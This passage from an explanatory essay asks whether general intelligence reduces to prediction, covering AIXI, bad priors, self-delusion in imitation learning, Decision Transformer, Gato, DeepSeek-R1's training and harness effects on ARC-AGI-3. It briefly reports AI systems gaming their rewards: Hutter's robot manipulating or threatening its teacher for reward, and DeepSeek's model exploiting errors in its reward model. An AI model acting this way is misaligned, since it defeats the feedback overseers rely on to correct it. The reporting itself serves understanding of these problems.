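That last sum is the ideal predictor's weighted vote, except that the programs now take the agent's actions as input. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. Each of the other sums averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action at that point.

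Suppose the agent can press one of two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 6. The right lever gives either 10 every time or nothing, and the program for a lever that gives nothing is one bit shorter, so it has twice the weight. The right lever therefore has a one in three chance of giving 10. With one press remaining, it averages 3.3, so AIXI presses the left lever. With four presses remaining, pressing the left lever every time gives a total of 24. Trying the right lever first gives a total of 40 if it works and 18 if it doesn't, because the agent then switches to the left one. The average is 25.3, so AIXI tries the right lever. No fixed list of four presses averages more than 24. AIXI does better because it can choose each press after seeing the earlier rewards, which is why the formula alternates between max and Σ.

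Hutter adds a reward, a horizon (the number m) and a search over plans to the predictor. These would take only a few lines of code, about as small an addition as a defender of the ideal claim could hope for. But the search is enormous. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses in each cycle, ten cycles give 10^20 branches, ten billion times as many as Tyler's count, which left out the environment's responses. The choice of horizon can also change the agent's decision, as it does with the levers. And somebody has to supply a reward that is high when the agent does what people want. Hutter suggests that a robot's reward could combine its battery level with marks from a teacher, and he lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the ways the robot might get more reward.

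*From AGI to ASI* notes that no agent can score higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the measure averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with the same weights that AIXI uses. Nobody can compute either the measure or AIXI.

Researchers have built a small approximation that replaces the vote among all programs with context tree weighting, and the full search with a sampling method from computer Go. Without being given the rules, it learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of old arcade games in this way. In 2015, DeepMind reported an algorithm that learned 49 Atari games, more than half of them to about the level of a professional games tester. It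 predicted only the future reward from each action, not the next screen.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an ideal version of this alternative, an agent that weighs possible predictors of total future reward instead of programs that reproduce every observation. The agent still depends on prediction, but somebody has to define a reward before it has anything to predict.

### How the choice of computer can ruin the agent

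The choice of computer that runs the programs has only a limited effect on the ideal predictor's total error. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that there is no such guarantee for AIXI.

For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, however foolish, there is a computer that gives about 99% of the weight to one particular world. While the agent follows the rule, this world produces exactly the same observations as the ordinary mixture of worlds, so no amount of experience lowers the 99%. Once the agent breaks the rule, this world gives zero reward forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, breaking the rule can be worth at most about 0.01, and AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. A person certain that leaving the village means death is in a similar position, since staying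 at home never provides evidence against the belief.

The rule could be to predict a sequence of bits with only one in three guesses correct. If each correct guess earns a reward, AIXI with this prior does worse than someone who guesses by tossing a coin. Yet its forecasts of the reward it will get by following the rule still become accurate.

The rigged computer needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the normal one. Using it would add at most about 7 bits to a predictor's total log loss, but an agent that uses it can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. The intelligence measure is just as sensitive to the choice of computer. AIXI has the highest score with one computer, but with another, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI,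 from taking any action at all.

The underlying problem is that the agent explores too little. A predictor receives its data regardless of what it believes, but an agent may never learn what an action does without trying it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a partial remedy called Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. But an agent that explores enough to escape every bad prior will also try actions it has good reason to think are disastrous. Leike and Hutter leave open what would count as optimal behaviour for a general agent.

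Nobody would choose such a computer on purpose. Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural, although no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. Their result still weakens the ideal claim, because an ideal predictor with a reward, a planning horizon and a search procedure does well only if its prior probabilities allow it to explore.

### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

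We can build an agent by imitation, apparently without a reward or a search. We record an expert at work, train a model to predict the expert's next action, and have the model carry out whatever it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this can fail even if the model predicts perfectly.

In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that box. Recordings of him show which box he opened and what was in it, but not what he knew beforehand. A model trained on these recordings correctly gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model correctly predicts the prize with probability 1.

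Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 at random, and this choice becomes part of the sequence it uses to predict what comes next. In the recordings, the prize always followed a choice of box 1, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty. But the true probability is one half, because the model had no information about where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

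Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(a). The model may learn from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it chose it. For the boxes, the two calculations are

P(prize | a) = 1,

P(prize | do(a)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

The delusion can also prevent learning. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert who knows which of five levers is best. He pulls that lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose a model that imitates him pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that lever 3 is best, relative to any other lever, to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model assigns a higher probability to lever 3 being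 best after losing on it.

In one run, such a model pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won 5 times, although lever 1 was the best. Two of the three published runs settled on a wrong lever. In the three runs where its actions were treated as interventions, the model tried more levers and mostly chose the best one by the end.

A model can learn to make this distinction if the expert is present during training. The model acts, the expert says what he would have done in its place, and the model's log loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. With recordings alone, the problem is unsolved in general, and more data of the same kind can't fix it. If the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's choice doesn't help, since the prize may have been somewhere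 else in that one.

A language model faces the same problem when it invents a fact and then continues as if a well-informed person had written it. But the delusion arises only when the expert knows something the model can't observe. If a driver relies only on what the car's camera also records, for example, imitating the driver doesn't cause this error. This is why Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains.

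### Asking a predictor for a high score

Plain imitation copies bad play along with good. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) kept the prediction task but added reward to the data. Each recorded episode becomes a sequence of triples containing the total reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken, and a transformer learns to predict the action. To choose actions without searching over plans, the user enters a high total for the reward still to come, carries out the predicted action, subtracts any reward received from that total and repeats.

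For example, if each step through a network of points has a reward of −1, the model trained only on random walks can produce shortest paths when asked for the highest possible total reward.

The team compared this method with CQL, a leading reinforcement learning method for recorded data, and with plain imitation. In the first five rows, a score of 100 matches an expert program or a professional player. The last row gives the success rate on a task in which the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door.

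| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitating all episodes | Imitating only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (average of eight data sets) | 56.1 | 43.5 | 39.5 | 56.7 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Key and door | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |

Some of the success may come simply from imitating good episodes. On the robots and the key task, throwing away the poor episodes and imitating the rest worked just as well, as the last column shows. On the Atari games, where the experiments used only 1% of the available data, the Decision Transformer did much better than this method, probably because it could also learn from the poor episodes. The transformer itself may matter less than the name suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*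 (2026) reports that a small, simple network given the desired total matched the Decision Transformer on most of the robot tasks.

Asking a model for a high score works badly when luck plays a part. Suppose a safe action always scores 5, while a gamble scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Every recorded episode that scored 10 used the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will gamble and average 1 instead of 5. Ortega and colleagues see this as another self-delusion, since asking for a result is no evidence that the world will be favourable.

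The recordings must also include episodes that begin where the agent begins and end with a high reward, as *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) notes. If one episode starts well and ends badly, and another does the opposite, an ideal agent would combine the two good halves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this "trajectory stitching" and treats the lack of it as the method's central limitation.

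### One network for 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to many more tasks. Its model, Gato, is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that takes in text, images, button presses and robot joint movements as one stream of tokens. Using the same parameters for every task, it can chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of 604 simulated tasks, it scored above 50% on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the level of the expert for that task.

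This was impressive evidence that prediction can combine many skills in one network. But the experts in the simulated tasks were mostly specialist programs trained by reinforcement learning. The team recorded their play during that training and kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's reward, so Gato didn't have to discover how to act. The experts still outplayed it on Atari, where Gato reached or beat the average human score on 23 games. A version trained only on Atari did so on 44, so combining so many tasks in a network of this size also reduced performance.

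Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, and one image could use more than a hundred of them, so it sometimes had only a few moments of a game to work from. Showing it a demonstration of a new task did little good, so the team had to train it further. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model trained only on those demonstrations. However, Gato's earlier training didn't help it learn a boxing game.

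Reed and colleagues also had to guard against self-delusion, because different tasks can look alike and the model might wrongly treat its own first action as evidence of which task it was doing. They began each trial with a successful demonstration to show the model the task. A later system, described in *RoboCat* (2023), follows Gato's training procedure but also generates some of its own training data. People demonstrate a new robot task 100 to 1,000 times, the system learns from the demonstrations, and then it practises the task to produce more data for the next round of training.

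Gato and the standard Decision Transformer learn to predict what a skilled player would do. They don't learn to make the forecasts of the environment that AIXI and Tyler's scheme rely on. Gato's training ignores its errors in predicting images and other observations, and Chen and colleagues found that predicting future situations didn't improve the Decision Transformer's results.

### Outplaying the players in the data

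An imitator can still surpass the people it imitates. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. The model reached a rating of about 1,500 when it nearly always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

Suppose in some position each player finds the good move 40% of the time and makes each of three blunders 20% of the time. A model that picks moves at these frequencies blunders as often as the players do, but one that always picks the most likely move plays the good one every time, as if the players had voted. This only requires adding a rule to the predictor for choosing the most likely move.

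This works only if the players make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the model will too. Voting can remove individual slips, but it can't select a good move that hardly anyone plays. A second model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, which the team attributed to less variety in the data.

### Whether errors must accumulate

Yann LeCun has argued that any system that produces its output one token at a time is bound to fail on long tasks. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

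The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the checking and backtracking that Bachmann and Nagarajan mention. If an agent catches and corrects nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. At 1,000 steps, the chance falls back to 37%. A second, independent check, equally good, would restore it to 90%. Each such check therefore allows tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, although LeCun's problem remains for longer tasks.

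METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, it estimated this length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model wrote 100,000 tokens during such a task and made a fatal error every hundred tokens on average, it would practically never finish. To succeed half the time, it could make only about one fatal error per 144,000 tokens.

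Either fatal errors are much rarer than LeCun's example assumes, or the models recover from most of their mistakes. Models still fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, as he would expect, but they can now complete much longer tasks than before. These results don't show that prediction alone is enough, because the models METR tested had also been trained with reinforcement learning and worked inside software that let them run programs and see the output.

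### Sutton's objection

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that a language model has no real goal, because a goal has to be about the world and predicting the next token doesn't change the world. He also said that it receives no feedback from the world on whether its output was right, so it can't learn from experience in ordinary use.

Predicting the next token can fairly be called a goal, and the model gets feedback on it by comparing its prediction with the true next token. But that feedback only concerns what some writer put next, and the text would have been the same whatever the model predicted. If a model predicts that a bridge design is safe, it can learn from pretraining that the author agreed, but pretraining doesn't include building the bridge to see whether it stands.

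Sutton's objection therefore concerns the same gap as AIXI's reward and the exploration problem. It is a strong argument against the view that pretraining alone produces a capable agent, but a weaker one against the view that pretraining provides most of what such an agent needs, because developers can add a goal and feedback afterwards by reinforcement learning. How much of the work remains after pretraining is an empirical question.

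### Whether a capable agent must contain a predictor

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 pulls: the gate opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. A capable agent chooses the second because it is far more likely. We then raise the dividing line until the agent switches to the first goal. The switch happens near 70, which gives an estimate of the 70% probability. Repeating this for every action in every situation gives a complete model of how the environment responds. The estimates are more accurate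 when the goals are longer and when the agent's performance is closer to the best possible.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe the current state, that the rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. Most real environments violate at least one of these conditions. The agent must also do reasonably well on all the goals in a large family, including odd ones like those above. An agent that optimizes only for the next step, or is very good at only one task, need not have learned such a model.

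Within those limits, the result supports Tyler's view that prediction is an essential part of intelligence, since no method of building such an agent can avoid it. But it reduces prediction to acting, and Tyler's programme needs the opposite reduction. Similarly, a good chess player must know how the pieces move, but that knowledge isn't enough to play well. The theorem also leaves open how much work it takes to get from an accurate model to good decisions.

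## What developers add after training on prediction

A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues text. After the question "What is the capital of Peru?" it may write "What is the capital of Chile?", because many web pages contain lists of quiz questions. Developers do a good deal more before they release a system, partly to supply the goal and the feedback that Sutton says pretraining lacks. These additions are, in practice, the extra engineering needed when intelligence is reduced to prediction, and only some of them still train the model to predict.

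| Addition | What developers put in | What changes | Is the objective still prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on examples | Instructions with good answers | The model's parameters | Yes, log loss on the answers |
| Learning from preferences | Judgements about which of two answers is better | The model's parameters, guided by a second model that scores answers | Only for the second model |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Problems and a program that checks the answers | The model's parameters | No, the objective is reward |
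| Tools, memory and the harness | Software, such as a search engine, stored notes and the program that runs the model | What the model receives and what its output can do | No training takes place |

### Examples and preferences

Tuning a model on examples is further training on prediction, using a small and carefully chosen body of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about its model of that name, reports that the company tuned the model on about 805,000 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as many.

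Preferences are useful when it is easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. A second model, called a reward model, gives each answer a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers judges will choose, with log loss on each comparison. The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the predicted probability that the judges choose A is 88%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the main model produce answers with high scores, whether or not anyone would have written them.

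The judges are often people, but DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare the answers. The model compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek used preference scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. When it trained on them for longer, the new model's score kept rising while its results on programming contests got worse, which suggests it was exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

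### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A program that checks answers is harder to fool than a reward model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without tuning it on examples first. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer and the right format. The training procedure gave each answer a weight,

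A = (r − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the reward for format, each right answer has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a person had written the answers and every weight were 1, this would be essentially the same as training on log loss. Here, the model writes the answers and the rewards determine the weights.

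After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and DeepSeek counted the most common answer. (Early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), repeat the 71.0% from the paper's first version instead of 77.9%.) Reworded AIME problems may have been in the pretraining data, but R1-Zero also solved 88.1% of the problems from a Chinese olympiad held after that data's cutoff date.

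The answers became longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek regards this as evidence that the model had learned to check its own work. But in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the base model's answers included this kind of reconsideration before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of worked reasoning, and that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

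R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the final model, R1, in several stages. The table gives each version's scores. AlpacaEval uses another language model to compare answers to everyday requests.

| Version | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 (%) | Following precise instructions (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
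| Dev1 | Base model, then thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model, then 805,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning with checkers and preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Dev3 matched R1-Zero on AIME, although DeepSeek had trained it only to predict. But about 600,000 of its training examples were reasoning problems with correct solutions that DeepSeek had selected from the output of the first round of reinforcement learning. Prediction was enough to learn the skill once reinforcement learning had produced suitable text. Similarly, in Malach's theorem, most of the difficulty is in getting texts that spell out the steps.

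### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as eliciting an ability if it only makes the model more reliable at something it could already do, and as creating one if it extends what the model can do. A higher test score could result from either.

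Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after reinforcement learning it solves A in 90% and B in none. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems (for B, the chance is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%), while the trained model solves only A.

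The team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, though this check covered only two problems. Tuning a model on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did enable it to solve more problems.

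*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught one model to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards, another by working backwards, and a third to do both. Reinforcement learning taught the third model to choose the better method for each kind of problem. On harder problems, the other two levelled off at about 60% and 50%, because each had only one method.

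One reply is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on many kinds of problems, and reported that it learned to solve some that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining, and found that their scores rose whether they had one attempt at each problem or 32. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning does more than rerank answers the model could already give, but Yue and colleagues tested models released by the same project and reached the opposite conclusion.

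Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to extend a model's abilities because the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every answer gets zero weight. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. They tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, applied reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of 0.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions probably supplied the new abilities.

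Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that what reinforcement learning can add depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make it do so more often. If it can do each step but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it the combination, provided that some attempts succeed. If it can't do one of the steps, developers have to teach it that step first. In Qu's experiments, some small models that could do every step still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution to reward. Giving them a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to get learning started.

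This is the most convincing account so far, and it makes the original question less important. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so whether a solution was "already there" depends on how many attempts we allow. If a task has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about once in five billion attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, as in LeCun's example, it succeeds 37% of the time. The base model could do every step, but we wouldn't have seen it complete the whole task in any practical number of attempts. For someone who wants the task done, the trained model has a new ability, even if training only made old steps more reliable.

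### One model, two harnesses

Developers can also improve a system without changing its parameters, for example by changing the harness, the software that connects the model to its task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with another harness, for about $19,000.

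The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's system for managing context, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

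This harness contains no knowledge of the games; it preserves the model's own reasoning. That is a reason not to credit it with over a third of the ability. A person who kept nothing but a few notes between moves would also do badly, and we wouldn't credit an ordinary memory with solving the puzzle. On this view, the model already had the ability, and the standard harness prevented the model from using it.

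The choice of model also affects the score. With the standard harness, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so replacing the model raised the score by 55 points, while replacing the harness raised it by 37. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol also did much better when it could keep its reasoning, but three times 7.8% is still far below Astra's lower score. Strands Agents claims a much larger effect from its own harness, which it says raised the score of Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it is weak evidence without an independent test on unpublished games.

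### How much people still have to add

Someone who thinks that prediction supplied most of the ability can point to how little computation the later training can take. DeepSeek used 147,000 processor-hours to turn its base model into R1, including the work on R1-Zero. That added only 5% or 6% to the roughly 2.7 million hours it had reported for pretraining on the same type of chip. Reinforcement learning also has to start with a good predictor. A network that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts, so it would almost certainly never receive a reward. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that base models that solved more problems when given several attempts generally did better after reinforcement learning.

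Someone who thinks the later training was decisive can reply that R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold with that small amount of computation. A base model that finds the right answer once in 64 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Some companies also now devote a larger share of their computation to this later training. In July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend.

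The reduction is better judged by how much people have to add for each new kind of task than by what percentage of the credit goes to prediction, because prediction and later training depend on each other. For contest programming, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two websites, but the original tests were not public. It had a model write programs to generate new tests, then kept the tests that could distinguish known correct solutions from known wrong ones. This is real engineering, but a small team can do it, and the same training procedure then works on all the problems.

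Nobody has an equally reliable checker for writing. *DeepSeek-R1* describes reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge, because a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a reward model. Developers therefore have to add little where a program can easily check the result, and much more where judging it takes skill. Training on prediction doesn't have this problem, since any text already contains the correct answers.

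### Learning from less data

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people. He likened them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. He expects another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career. He suggested that developers often choose reinforcement learning tasks with published tests in mind, which would help explain why models do better on tests than in ordinary work.

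DeepSeek's results fit this description. Its earlier assistant had a programming contest rating of 1,134, while R1 reached 2,029, higher than 96% of human competitors. On a test of repairing real software, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek explains that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each result takes a long time. A person who improved that much at contest problems would probably have improved more at repairing software too.

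Models also learn from far more data than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or perhaps 300 million tokens. DeepSeek's base model was trained on about 50,000 times as many tokens. This comparison leaves out everything people see and touch, and whatever evolution built into the brain. Sutskever replies that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people specifically for them, yet people learn these quickly too.

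Some results from 2026 are evidence against the broadest version of his claim. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, and that it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own. So a model with enough training can learn some new things from very little experience. But Astra might not learn an unfamiliar job as quickly, because OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, and small games with exact rules suit a model that is good at logic. Learning quickly after training also doesn't make the original training more efficient.

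### Learning after release

People continue to learn while they work, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Developers could keep training the model on each day's work, but this can damage what it already knows. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tuning models on examples of mathematics lowered their scores on six tests of other subjects by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left those scores almost unchanged, but it requires problems with checkable answers, which most daily work doesn't provide.

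Developers use the harness as a substitute for continual learning. It keeps notes and earlier reasoning and gives them back to the model, whose predictions then change although its parameters don't. Astra's two scores show that this can work well but depends heavily on the details. However, Astra's memory had to last for only one game. A bookkeeper who has spent a year with a firm knows thousands of small things about its customers, and has become faster and better at noticing errors. Notes can hold many of these facts, but it is much less clear that they can replace a year of practice.

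The ideal predictor doesn't need a separate method for continual learning, because it bases every prediction on the entire past. A transformer can directly use only the text that fits in its context. For everything else, it has to rely on its fixed parameters or on notes that may leave out something important.

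## Whether a measurable proxy makes an open-ended goal tractable

A contestant in the NanoGPT speedrun finds out within minutes whether a change has helped, but someone who wants to build a generally intelligent machine has no such test. In 1973 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, drew a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems that explains the difference. Roitblat (2025) summarises it in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. A well-structured problem, such as a Rubik's cube, has a definite test for a solution, a known starting point and goal, and a set of possible moves between them. Protecting Venice from the sea is ill-structured. Engineers first have to decide whether to raise the city, build flood barriers or help cut carbon emissions, and they may never be sure that they chose well.

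Roitblat considers general intelligence an ill-structured problem. Tyler wanted to work on compression instead, a well-structured problem, partly because progress on it is easy to measure. Log loss would then be a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that people improve in place of the goal itself.

A useful proxy takes little time and money to measure, so people can try many ideas. Small steps raise the score, so a half-right idea looks better than a wrong one. The proxy is hard to cheat, and it leaves room for improvement while the goal is still far away. Most importantly, higher scores continue to reflect progress toward the goal, even after people have spent years trying to raise them.

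Some problems can't be solved in small steps. Roitblat gives the example of trying to cover a chessboard that has two opposite corners removed with 31 dominoes, each covering two of the 62 remaining squares. Trying one arrangement after another gives no sign of getting closer. The dominoes can't cover the board, because each one covers a black square and a white square, and removing two corners of the same colour leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

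Roitblat's main complaint is that people turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones before any AI system starts work. He lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the types of layer, the training task and the prompt. In his account, the machine only adjusts the parameters. The list is a useful corrective, but automated systems can choose some of these things once there is a score, as they did with the optimiser settings in Prime Intellect's experiments. Choosing the training task and deciding what counts as progress are much harder to hand over, because they determine the score.

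### Chess as a proxy

Chess did well on every criterion except the most important one, because winning did not require general intelligence. Games take few resources to run, ratings rise a few points at a time, and the opponent makes cheating difficult. Programs also kept improving long after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter and others had expected winning at chess to require general intelligence. Instead, programmers reduced the game to searching a tree of moves and countermoves, which produced programs that could do little else.

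In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains why skill at chess failed as a proxy for intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that also apply to other tasks. A chess program's developers may have done that learning for it. When critics say that a new program "isn't really thinking", AI researchers sometimes accuse them of moving the goalposts. Chollet replies that these researchers are confusing the intelligence of the people who wrote the program with the program they produced.

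Prediction is a broader target because text covers cookery and contract law as well as chess, and a trick that works on one subject often fails on others. But developers can still do much of the learning themselves, as the longest-running text compression contest shows.

### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize uses almost the same quantity as language-model pretraining, under very different rules. A contestant must turn a fixed gigabyte of English Wikipedia into a program that recreates it exactly without any other input. The Hutter Prize rules add the size of this file to the size of the compressor, and the award is

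€500,000 × (L − S) / L,

where S is the new total and L is the previous record. An improvement of less than 1% wins nothing. The programs may use 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor, and must finish in about 50 hours on the organisers' test machine. They may fail on every other file in the world. Winners have to publish their source code.

The Hutter Prize website, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.886 bits per byte of text, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. Four winning entries in five years reduced the record by 5%, from 116,673,681 bytes in July 2019. The eight awards listed since 2006 total about €37,900.

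*fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) describes the winning program, which blends the predictions of 461 small models and loads a list of 44,515 words. The program strips words to their stems, distinguishes articles from conjunctions, and recognises Wikipedia's codes for links and templates. Orav and Knoll also put similar Wikipedia articles next to each other, using an outside neural network to measure similarity, and then moved some types of page by hand. To stay within the time limit, they removed 13 predictors from one part of the program so that another part could be slower and more complex.

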